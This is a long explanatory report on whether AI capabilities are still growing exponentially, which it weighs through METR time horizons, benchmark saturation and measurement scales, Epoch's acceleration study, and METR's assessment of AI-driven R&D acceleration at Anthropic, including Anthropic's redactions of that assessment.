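The preprint later became a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), titled *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The new title replaces the February title's question with a statement and drops the subtitle "A Competing Hypothesis". The abstract hardly changed. It reports the same inflection point in the past, mentions no newer data, repeats that the goal is not a rigorous forecast, and adds a call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts. The new title overstates the argument, because showing that an S-curve also fits the data does not rule out exponential growth.

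### What METR measured next

METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, about two weeks after the preprint. A correction in March lowered the estimate to about 12 hours, still more than three times the fitted ceiling. Scott Alexander later used the preprint as a cautionary example in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. In May METR added an estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it had tested in March. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives that estimate as at least 16 hours.

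These figures come from the expanded task suite that METR introduced in January 2026, so the old 200-minute ceiling does not carry over exactly. On the new suite, GPT-5 alone went from 138 minutes to 214. The estimates on the new suite are:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
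| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first four rows are METR's January figures. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had raised its estimates for recent models by up to a quarter. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes this correction, so the table slightly understates the growth since 2025.

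GPT-5 allows a test that doesn't depend on the old ceiling. It came out two months after the supposed inflection point, and a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at that point, so no later model on the curve could have a horizon more than twice as long as GPT-5's. The estimate for Mythos is at least 4.5 times as long, which is more than two doublings. Even the bottom of its interval, 8.5 hours, is 2.4 times GPT-5's estimate. A Gompertz curve has its inflection point at a smaller fraction of its ceiling, which leaves room for about 1.4 doublings, still fewer than the Mythos estimate requires.

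The monthly gains also increased, whereas they would shrink on a curve past its inflection point. On the new suite, the horizon grew by about 29 minutes a month from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5, and by about the same from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5. Ge and colleagues were therefore right that progress in 2025 looked roughly linear. But between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the estimate rose by about 400 minutes in two and a half months, or 160 minutes a month.

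The estimate for Opus 4.6 would not settle the question by itself. The lower end of its interval is only 1.4 times GPT-5's estimate, and METR found the figure unusually sensitive to how the data were analyzed. When METR altered the data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved the model's record. Occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted success curve decline too gradually as tasks got longer, which raised the original estimate.

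A few public tasks also had a large effect on the estimate for Opus 4.6, which succeeded every time on one that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the high scores were legitimate. When METR left those tasks out and corrected for noise in the human working times, Opus 4.6's horizon was about 5 hours 20 minutes. That is above the 200-minute ceiling on the old suite, but only 1.5 times GPT-5's estimate on the new one.

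Mythos is stronger evidence, but its horizon is close to the limit of what METR could measure, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. In the January note, METR also credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with the point that a systematic error in the estimated human times for long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. The same error would affect Mythos even more, because its result depends heavily on long tasks.

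The June 2025 date could be right only if the true horizon of Mythos were at least 55% lower than 16 hours and GPT-5's stayed the same. This is possible, since METR could not rule out a correction of up to 60% for the most capable models, but its best guess was about 30%. When METR capped every task length at 8 hours, in case the longest estimates were too high, recent horizons fell by only 10% to 15%.

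An inflection point at the very end of 2025 is harder to exclude. The estimated task length for Mythos is about three times that for Opus 4.5, but the lower end of its interval is only 1.6 times the Opus 4.5 estimate, which a logistic curve would allow. The sharp rise in monthly gains after November still makes that date unlikely.

METR's original exponential also fit the new measurements poorly. Starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes in November 2025, a seven-month doubling time gives about 4.5 hours in March 2026. METR's estimate for Mythos is more than three times that, and the change of task suite is unlikely to account for all of the difference. Ge and colleagues were right that the exponential was a fragile forecast, but it was too low.

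Their two-part model has not been tested in the same way, because its projection diverges from METR's exponential only in July 2026 and, as Nguyen and Fithian note, METR's chart ended with Mythos in May. Evidence for later months has to come from other measures, including METR's November 2026 update.

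## Does the answer depend on how capability is measured?

Whether progress appears to be slowing often depends on how capability is measured. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on one set of very hard mathematics problems and 3% on another. AI looks close to the end of an S-curve on the first set but close to the start on the second. Even the results of a single test can show progress slowing on one scale and speeding up on another. Only a complete halt would look the same on every scale, provided a better model could still score higher on the test.

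### Scores that run out of room

A score with a maximum of 100% has to flatten as models get near it, however the technology develops. FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI, went through a whole S-curve in 14 months. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro reached 13% that autumn, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and The Decoder put GPT-5.2 Pro at 31% in January 2026. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro in March. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 97.6% in September. Later models can gain at most 2.4 points, so the line will be nearly flat even if AI goes on to prove much harder theorems.

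The steepest part of that climb is also exaggerated, because the benchmark changed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a second version of FrontierMath in June, after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. The ranking of models stayed similar, but all the scores went up. In Tier 4, according to the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch corrected 12 of the 48 problems and removed 7, which left 29 untouched. GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 38% by solving 18 of the original 48. If all 18 were among the 29 untouched problems, the model had already solved 62% of those, and the jump to 88% three months later was about half as large as it looks.

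Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert reasoning across many subjects, is further from its maximum. Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8% when they introduced it in early 2025, and Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The later model could use tools, so the comparison is rough, but the gain is about 3 points a month. At that pace the score would reach 100% in the summer of 2027, so the gains must slow by then, or sooner if the answer key contains errors.

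Models can also do well on a benchmark because they have seen the questions. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, attribute saturation partly to better models and partly to test questions that have probably ended up in training data. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems. Leaked answers would make a model do better on those 28 than on the 20 that Epoch kept back, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 and 55% of the 20.

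The 3% comes from a benchmark on which models still have plenty of room to improve. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes a set of 68 significant unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős and chosen by the mathematician Thomas Bloom. Models had to prove or disprove each one in a form that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra settled two. The other four models settled none, although two of them, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, had scored 83% and 88% on Tier 4. A test that is too hard hides differences between models, as does one that is too easy. Erdős scores up to the summer of 2026 would have stayed at zero during a year of very fast progress in mathematics.

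### One set of results on several scales

An inflection point can appear, move or vanish without any change in the results. Suppose that all the questions in an exam are equally hard, and that the odds of a right answer triple every quarter as new models come out:

| Quarter | Share of answers right | Odds of a right answer | Chance of ten right in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6% | 1 to 27 | Almost 0% |
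| 1 | 10% | 1 to 9 | Almost 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 1 to 3 | Almost 0% |
| 3 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 75% | 3 to 1 | 6% |
| 5 | 90% | 9 to 1 | 35% |
| 6 | 96.4% | 27 to 1 | 70% |
| 7 | 98.8% | 81 to 1 | 88% |

The share of right answers follows a logistic curve with its inflection point in quarter 3. The odds of a right answer grow exponentially, with no inflection point, and their logarithm rises in a straight line. The chance of ten right answers in a row has its inflection point about six months later, just after quarter 5. Between quarters 5 and 6, the share of right answers rises by only 6 points, while the chance of ten in a row rises by 35 points, its largest quarterly gain.

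All of these scales rank the models in the same order, and each has a sensible use. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the logarithm of the odds. The chance of getting ten answers right in a row is a reasonable model of a long task in which a single mistake spoils the result.

Real scores can be just as ambiguous. The best Tier 4 score rose by about 13 percentage points every three months between July 2025 and January 2026. Between June and September 2026 it rose by 10 points, from 36 to 40 right answers out of 41, so progress slowed by this measure. But the odds of a right answer roughly tripled every three months in the earlier period and rose more than fivefold in the later one, which is an acceleration. Neither reading deserves much confidence. If GPT-6 Astra had missed one more problem, the odds would have risen only 2.7-fold and would show no acceleration.

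Different tests can rank the same models in different orders. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by 10 points on Tier 4 and lost to it by 8 on Humanity's Last Exam. In September, Epoch AI's *AI in math* put Astra ahead on the overall ECI and on a version built from mathematics tests, but behind on a version built from software tests. A forecaster who followed only mathematics could therefore date the latest advance to a different model than a forecaster who followed only software.

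### Lewis's case against every scale

Lewis argued in August 2026 that this problem affects all measures of AI capability. To say that progress is slowing, a forecaster has to compare the sizes of two improvements. That requires equal units, such as degrees Celsius, each of which is the same amount of warming. To say that capability grows exponentially also requires a true zero, so that "twice as much" makes sense. Celsius has no true zero, so 2 degrees is not twice as hot as 1. In Lewis's view, no existing measure of AI capability has even equal units, so "exponential" and "hitting a wall" have no firm meaning when applied to capability in general.

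The difficulty is relating the number to the ability people care about. Someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, because speed over a short distance is more or less what "fast" means. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, but is not 50% better. We can use the scores to rank the two people, but can infer very little about the size of the gap between them.

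Combining many tests does not remove the problem. The ECI's units depend on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow a logistic curve as capability rises. Lewis points out that Epoch's researchers fitted the data equally well with a straight line cut off at the top and bottom, but admits that this choice makes little difference to the broad trend. A more serious worry is that people design new benchmarks around the models of the day. From 2024 onwards, many new benchmarks tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the strengths of the new reasoning models. They also separated strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks did. Some of the ECI's faster rise since 2024 might therefore come from the change in benchmarks.

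Lewis suspects something similar in METR's suite, where the easiest quarter of the tasks are very short actions that seem to separate models less sharply than the longer tasks do. If that is right, the ECI and METR's time horizon share a flaw, and their agreement about 2024 is weaker evidence than it would be if the two measurements were independent. Lewis calls this far from conclusive. The ECI's method is supposed to adjust for sharper tests, and the same pattern would appear if it had adjusted correctly.

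On METR's suite, each extra 6 percentage points of tasks completed corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon. So results that look like steady progress as a percentage look like exponential growth in hours. Lewis's explanation is that the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder relative to that person's ability, so an AI that improves by equal steps will complete tasks of exponentially increasing length.

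Lewis also thinks that taking hours literally leads to absurd results. METR's horizon went from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that one upgrade would be a bigger advance than everything from the invention of computing up to Opus 4.5. This argument is weaker than it looks, because anything that more than doubles grows by more than its previous total. A company whose revenue rises from $293 million to $719 million in a year has added more than it had ever earned in a year, but nobody concludes that revenue is a meaningless number. The example persuades only people who already feel that capability cannot work like revenue, although most people probably do.

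### Are hours of work a better unit?

The natural reply to Lewis is that hours of human work matter in their own right. Employers pay for them, so an AI that goes from doing 8-hour tasks to 16-hour ones has gained something definite, whatever "capability" means. Lizka (2026) takes roughly this position in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*. Lizka is as critical as Lewis of most benchmarks. For example, FrontierMath's first three tiers have about 300 problems, so a sudden gain of 20 percentage points is 60 problems, and a model might solve all 60 by picking up one missing skill. But Lizka exempts METR's time horizons, along with measures such as AI agents' profits, because they estimate real quantities.

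Lewis accepts that "twice as long" might mean something like "twice as useful", but thinks this helps only a little. Completing 8-hour test tasks is different from doing a day's work in an ordinary job. A task's length in hours also depends on who does it. On maintenance tasks from METR's own code, METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as the outside professionals it had hired.

That last point casts more doubt on the horizon's level than on its trend. If METR had timed people who were ten times as fast on everything, every horizon would be a tenth as long, but the doubling time would be the same. Lewis concedes this in a footnote. The trend would change only if the gap between fast and slow workers differed between long and short tasks.

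So the reply works for a narrower claim than people usually make. Even if Lewis's argument is right, there are definite answers to whether the length of task that AI can complete will double in the next four months and whether the doubling time is getting longer. But the argument does rule out inferring from those answers that "AI is getting exponentially more capable". It also means that anyone who announces an inflection point should name the scale, because a logistic curve in hours has no inflection point on a logarithmic axis.

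### Is every tenfold increase in task length equally hard?

A straight line on METR's chart shows steady growth in task length. It also shows steady growth in ability if multiplying the human time by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty for AI, as METR's method assumes. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption in October 2026 on METR's records for 228 tasks and 26 AI models.

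Nguyen and Fithian's baseline was a version of METR's formula in which success falls off equally steeply with task length for every model. They then replaced log t, the logarithm of task length, with f(log t), where f converts human time into difficulty for AI. The function f is a spline, a smooth curve made by joining simpler curves end to end. They used one f for all 26 models and let the data determine its shape, requiring only that f never fall, so that longer tasks could not count as easier.

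Their fuller model also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and lets related tasks resemble one another. It also allows for an AI model's tendency to succeed on all of its attempts at a task or on none. This happened in 83% of cases, while the baseline method would predict about 60%. Repeated attempts therefore add less information than the same number of independent attempts would.

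The fitted curve is nearly straight for most of its length, as METR assumed, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. In that range, AI models were almost as likely to complete a 15-minute task as a 4-minute one, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than the next tenfold step, from 30 minutes to 300.

Nguyen and Fithian checked whether the flat stretch was just a product of a more flexible formula by splitting the tasks into five groups, fitting the curves to four and predicting the results on the fifth. Both of their models beat the baseline on all 12 accuracy measures. Much of the improvement came from six AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, where a flat stretch should matter most. For most individual AI models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

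Measured progress can speed up temporarily if difficulty barely rises over some range of task lengths. Suppose that difficulty normally rises by one unit with each doubling of task length, but by only one unit in total between 2 and 30 minutes, which is almost four doublings. If AI ability rises by one unit every four months, the length of task that models can complete will grow from 2 to 30 minutes in four months. Its doubling time will fall from four months to about one, then return to four. A forecaster would see progress accelerate and then slow down, although ability had risen at the same pace throughout.

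However, this distortion mostly doesn't affect METR's published horizons. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the abilities from their fuller model, adjusting only the units, those abilities matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the horizons from their own model did. METR's method draws a straight line through the flat stretch, so for models in that range the minutes are wrong but the ability estimates are about right. On METR's chart, the step from 3 minutes to 30 represents about as much extra ability as the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. So the flat stretch explains less of the faster growth on the chart than it first seems to.

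Nguyen and Fithian write of the observed exponential growth that "we do not challenge it here", and their models do not use release dates. But they warn that difficulty may level off or climb steeply for tasks longer than about 30 hours, where METR's suite stops. A steep climb would slow the horizon's growth even if AI ability kept rising at the same rate, and on METR's chart that could look the same as the start of a plateau.

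### What a usable measure needs

A benchmark can reveal a real bend in progress only if it leaves room for scores above those of the best current models, and such benchmarks are getting harder to build. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the old approach as text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can finish in several hours. Epoch considers this approach obsolete and recommends dropping at least one of these features. The Erdős benchmark drops the requirement that human experts can finish the tasks, since nobody had solved any of its problems.

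Erdős scores depend on more than mathematical ability. Each model had $300 of computing and 72 hours per problem. When Epoch made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, GPT-6 Astra's total rose from two problems to five, after more than $220,000 of computing. The model also had to write its proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, which can be a lot of work in itself. An earlier AI proof about another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. A jump in the Erdős score could therefore come from better mathematics, better use of Lean or cheaper computing.

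A score has to mean the same thing over time, which requires keeping the tasks, budget and marking the same, or at least retesting old models under the new rules. New benchmarks can be added to the ECI as models near the top score on old ones, but Lewis's worry about tests that change along with the models then applies to it too. Ho and colleagues found in simulated data that their method could reliably detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months, but simulated benchmarks may not drift in the way real ones might.

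Equal units may matter less if a measure predicts well. A LessWrong reader of *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* asked why a warped scale should be a problem if it has produced a straight line so far, since straight lines often stay straight. This is a fair point about forecasting scores, and it can be tested by extending the line and checking it against the next models. But a straight line isn't enough to predict anything beyond the scores. On METR's software tasks, the time a task takes humans is a good guide to how hard AI will find it, but METR found that it was a poor guide for tasks that involve understanding videos.

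Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) notes that the ECI closely tracked the logarithm of METR's horizon until METR's tasks were no longer hard enough to measure the newest models. This agreement is encouraging, although both measures come from tests of the same models. Epoch would like to link the index to something outside the tests, perhaps the extra revenue that comes with each additional ECI point. That would make it much easier to say how much a change in the index's slope matters.

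## Did reasoning models speed progress up, and has the speed-up lasted?

Reasoning models sped up progress in mathematics and programming, and no broad measure up to November 2026 shows the faster pace ending. The evidence for the 2024 speed-up is fairly strong because the speed-up appears on several scales. A further speed-up may have begun in late 2025, but the best evidence for it comes from inside Anthropic, which has kept most of that evidence secret.

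### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematical ability, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code. The mathematics index applies item response theory to individual questions from FrontierMath and other tests, and is scaled like the ECI. A straight line on any of the four measures means a steady pace, which for the time horizon means exponential growth.

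They fitted eight curves to each measure:

| Curve | How progress behaves | Can it show a slowdown? |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | The pace never changes | No |
| Two straight lines | Reasoning models and other models each have their own level and pace | Yes, to a lower steady pace |
| A line with at most one bend | The pace may change once, at a date that the data determine | Yes, to a lower steady pace |
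| Log-augmented line | The pace rises, but by less and less | No |
| Quadratic | The pace rises by the same amount every year | No |
| Power law | The pace rises in proportion to some power of time | No |
| Exponential | The pace rises by a constant percentage | No |
| Hyperbola | Progress becomes infinite at a particular date | No |

None of these eight curves levels off, so the study can show that progress has accelerated but cannot rule out a coming plateau. Even if progress had started to flatten in early 2026, Epoch would have had to pick one of them as the best description.

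A flexible curve can fit the past closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch scored the curves on later data. It fitted each curve to the results up to a cut-off date, predicted the scores that followed, then added one more observation and repeated the process through the rest of the data. The first cut-off was June 2024 for the ECI, January 2024 for METR's horizon, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each cut-off.

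Developers now release models more often, which can make progress look faster than it is. To check for this, Epoch prepared the data in four ways. One version included only models that set a record, and another included only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two tracked the best available score each day, so that a month with many releases counted no more than a month with few. The main conclusions held in all four. Epoch also tested whether a different curve would fit best after removing single observations, or a tenth of the daily data at a time.

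### A jump and a steeper slope

Three of the four measures (the ECI, task length and mathematics) showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across these three, the pair of straight lines predicted best. Reasoning models started at a higher level than other models and improved two to three times as fast.

The jump and the steeper slope lead to very different forecasts. Suppose that an index rises by 8 points every year, apart from a single jump of 8 points in September 2024. Someone who compares September 2023 with September 2025 will find a gain of 24 points, or 12 a year, and may conclude that progress is now 50% faster. Someone who starts counting just after the jump will find 8 points a year, the same as before. A jump makes progress look faster only while the period of comparison includes it, whereas a steeper slope keeps adding to the gains. If task length had been doubling every seven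 months, a slope two to three times as steep would cut the doubling time to between 2.3 and 3.5 months.

Epoch could not determine the growth rate, because several of the accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines on any single measure. The two lines imply that progress sped up once, when reasoning models arrived, and has been steady since, while the accelerating curves imply that it is still speeding up. The two lines also benefit somewhat from hindsight, because Epoch chose to separate reasoning models from the rest after more than a year of strong results from them. A forecaster in late 2024 would have had one or two such models, too few to estimate a reliable slope.

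The label "reasoning" also covers several changes. Within the same few months, developers began to use more reinforcement learning, to have models write out intermediate steps, and to spend more computing power on each answer. The study shows when the pace changed, but cannot show which of these changes was responsible. That makes it hard to judge whether the gains will last, since each change could stop producing gains at a different time.

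WeirdML was the exception, with no sign of acceleration and results that a single straight line described best. Epoch suggests the reason may be that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on work under the test's unusual restrictions, which give models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. If so, reasoning models improved faster mainly at what their developers trained them to do. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could also have missed a real change of pace.

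The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Developers have worked hard on both, and the answers are easy to check. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

### Scores since April 2026

The ECI has continued to rise quickly. *The Epoch Brief* for 11 November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169. A few days later, Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched that score. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so the best score rose 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 points a year. In September, Epoch had put the average rise since September 2024 at about 14 points a year.

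This comparison depends on two individual models, and a new record may be partly luck. If Claude Fable 5.2's true score were 171 instead of 174, the rise since GPT-5 would be about 17 points a year, still no slower than the longer average. The slope of the public scores has not come close to halving, as it would at a logistic inflection point in task length. If 5 points still corresponded to one doubling of task length, the 24-point rise since GPT-5 would mean nearly five doublings, or one about every three months, but nobody can check that conversion well for the newest models.

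METR's update of 20 November, by Kinniment and colleagues, also covered public models. According to Newsroom America, METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, although models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement. This finding is more informative than another result from the old suite would be, because the new suite has longer tasks. Continued exponential growth is evidence against a slowdown, but not for a further acceleration.

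In April, Lee could not tell whether the apparent acceleration in METR's chart over the previous few months was real or a statistical artefact. The ECI scores since then come from many other benchmarks, so an artefact is now less likely to explain the whole rise.

Revenue growth is weak evidence, separate from benchmarks, of whether progress has sped up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 that the figures cover. Todd points out that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and that Anthropic's share of the total was rising. That shift could raise the combined growth rate even if neither company grew faster than before.

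The growth rate of a total can rise in this way even if the growth rates of its parts don't. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. Todd's figures could reflect customers moving to a faster-growing company as much as faster progress in AI.

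### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research and development (R&D). Between 12 August and 29 October, METR staff reviewed benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute (the computing power used in training), headcounts and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews.

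They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain about this figure and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have grown at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani quote METR's plainer version of the same result, that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

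The estimate is sensitive to METR's choices. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses. The figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR suggests that the gap between Anthropic's figure and this one may exist because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. In the first case, Anthropic's actual acceleration would be smaller than estimated.

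For a forecast about AI as a whole, 1.4 is the more relevant speed-up factor. If the ECI still tracked the logarithm of task length, a 1.4-fold speed-up would shorten a doubling time of 4 months to about 2.9 months, and a 1.9-fold speed-up would shorten it to about 2.1 months.

Multiplying Anthropic's speed-up by the one Epoch found could count some of the same acceleration twice. Epoch compared reasoning models with other models. METR compared the past year at Anthropic with an earlier period that included both kinds, since Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look faster by comparison.

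### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess, which it called substantially uncertain, was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI's help it would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate.

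That 80% applies only to October 2026. METR thinks other factors, which may include hiring, probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. *dprkay's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) notes that 2 of the 11 Anthropic researchers whom METR quotes named hiring as the biggest factor or one of the two biggest. Another preferred an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

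Staff gave much higher estimates of how much AI helped them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them, the polls were informal, and faster individuals do not make a company faster by the same amount. For example, a researcher who spends half the week waiting for experiments could become 12 times as fast at everything else and still finish less than twice as much work.

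Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly helps them with their work and rarely makes important contributions by itself. METR found no serious bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation and it was not confident in the result. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for risks from automated R&D, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

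### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. METR says the public must rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Members of its team disagreed about what the evidence meant, even with access to all of it.

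Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the redactions protected commercial secrets and avoided showing other developers how to go faster. In the statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but says "it's hard to say exactly how much".

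METR accepted no payment for the work, although Anthropic let it use its models for free. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes critics who doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

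None of this justifies dismissing the estimate of 1.9, which comes from a chart that outsiders can examine. The claim that AI caused most of the acceleration is much harder to assess because it rests largely on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

Both claims are also limited to tasks with clear measures of success. METR warns that the AECI's focus on such tasks could exaggerate the acceleration, and that many of its benchmarks are close to saturation. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from the ECI with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

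A constant gap would not affect the pace of progress, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. The data cover only five months and one company, but they are some evidence that benchmark scores overstate the recent pace.

### Public models and unreleased ones

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks AI progress is accelerating dangerously, concedes on thezvi that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably see one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule this interpretation out. METR had data on three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. Their scores helped raise the estimated acceleration to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had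 published with its Haiku 5.5 model.

An estimate of 1.7 could come from a single jump with no lasting change of pace, because a straight line fitted through a jump is too steep. To separate the jump from the later slope, dprkay redrew METR's chart and got a good fit from a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks later, to allow time for Mythos to affect Anthropic's research, gave 1.69. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached double only recently.

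The unreleased models are only slightly ahead of the public ones. An early version of Model 3 and the finished Model 2 each share a date with a public model, and the gaps are 1.6 to 1.7 points. METR's recent trend rises by about 29 points a year, so those gaps equal about three weeks of progress. The case for a steeper slope therefore depends on a handful of models from a few months, and dprkay accepts that the slope could be noise.

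Part of the recent pace also looks temporary. When dprkay left out the Mythos models, the recent trend showed Anthropic's Opus models improving by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the larger Mythos models. If both trends continued, Opus would soon overtake Mythos. dprkay suggests that the smaller models have been catching up by learning from the output of the larger ones, a technique called distillation. Once they have caught up, they can improve only as fast as the models they learn from, unless their developers find another source of gains.

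### Was the speed-up a temporary gain from reinforcement learning?

*METR Time Horizons* gives the rival explanation that the faster pace since 2024 is a temporary boost, which will fade in 2026 or 2027 once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending.

The arithmetic behind this is sound. Suppose total training compute grows fourfold a year, while the share for reinforcement learning rises from 2% to 50% in two years. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 20-fold a year. After that, the share can at most double, so this compute can soon grow only about as fast as the total, fourfold a year. If every tenfold increase in this compute added the same number of points to the ECI, the annual gain from reinforcement learning would fall by more than half, and progress would continue at a lower, steady pace.

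The explanation fits the timing of Epoch's results well, and it also fits the lack of acceleration on WeirdML. METR's findings at Anthropic do not refute it, because ruling out faster growth in total training compute does not rule out a shift of compute from one kind of training to another. METR saw compute figures for each kind of training but published no separate estimates of acceleration for them.

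But the predicted slowdown has not appeared yet. dprkay thinks reinforcement learning's share of training compute is already very high and may be impossible to double again, yet the best ECI score rose faster between August 2025 and November 2026 than its average rate since September 2024. AI's help with research may have begun to replace the gains from expanding reinforcement learning. METR's account is consistent with this, since METR gives AI most of the credit in October 2026 but not in late 2025. Or the slowdown may just be late. Models released in autumn 2026 reflect training decisions made months earlier, and the prediction runs to the end of 2027.

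## How far can training for reasoning be pushed?

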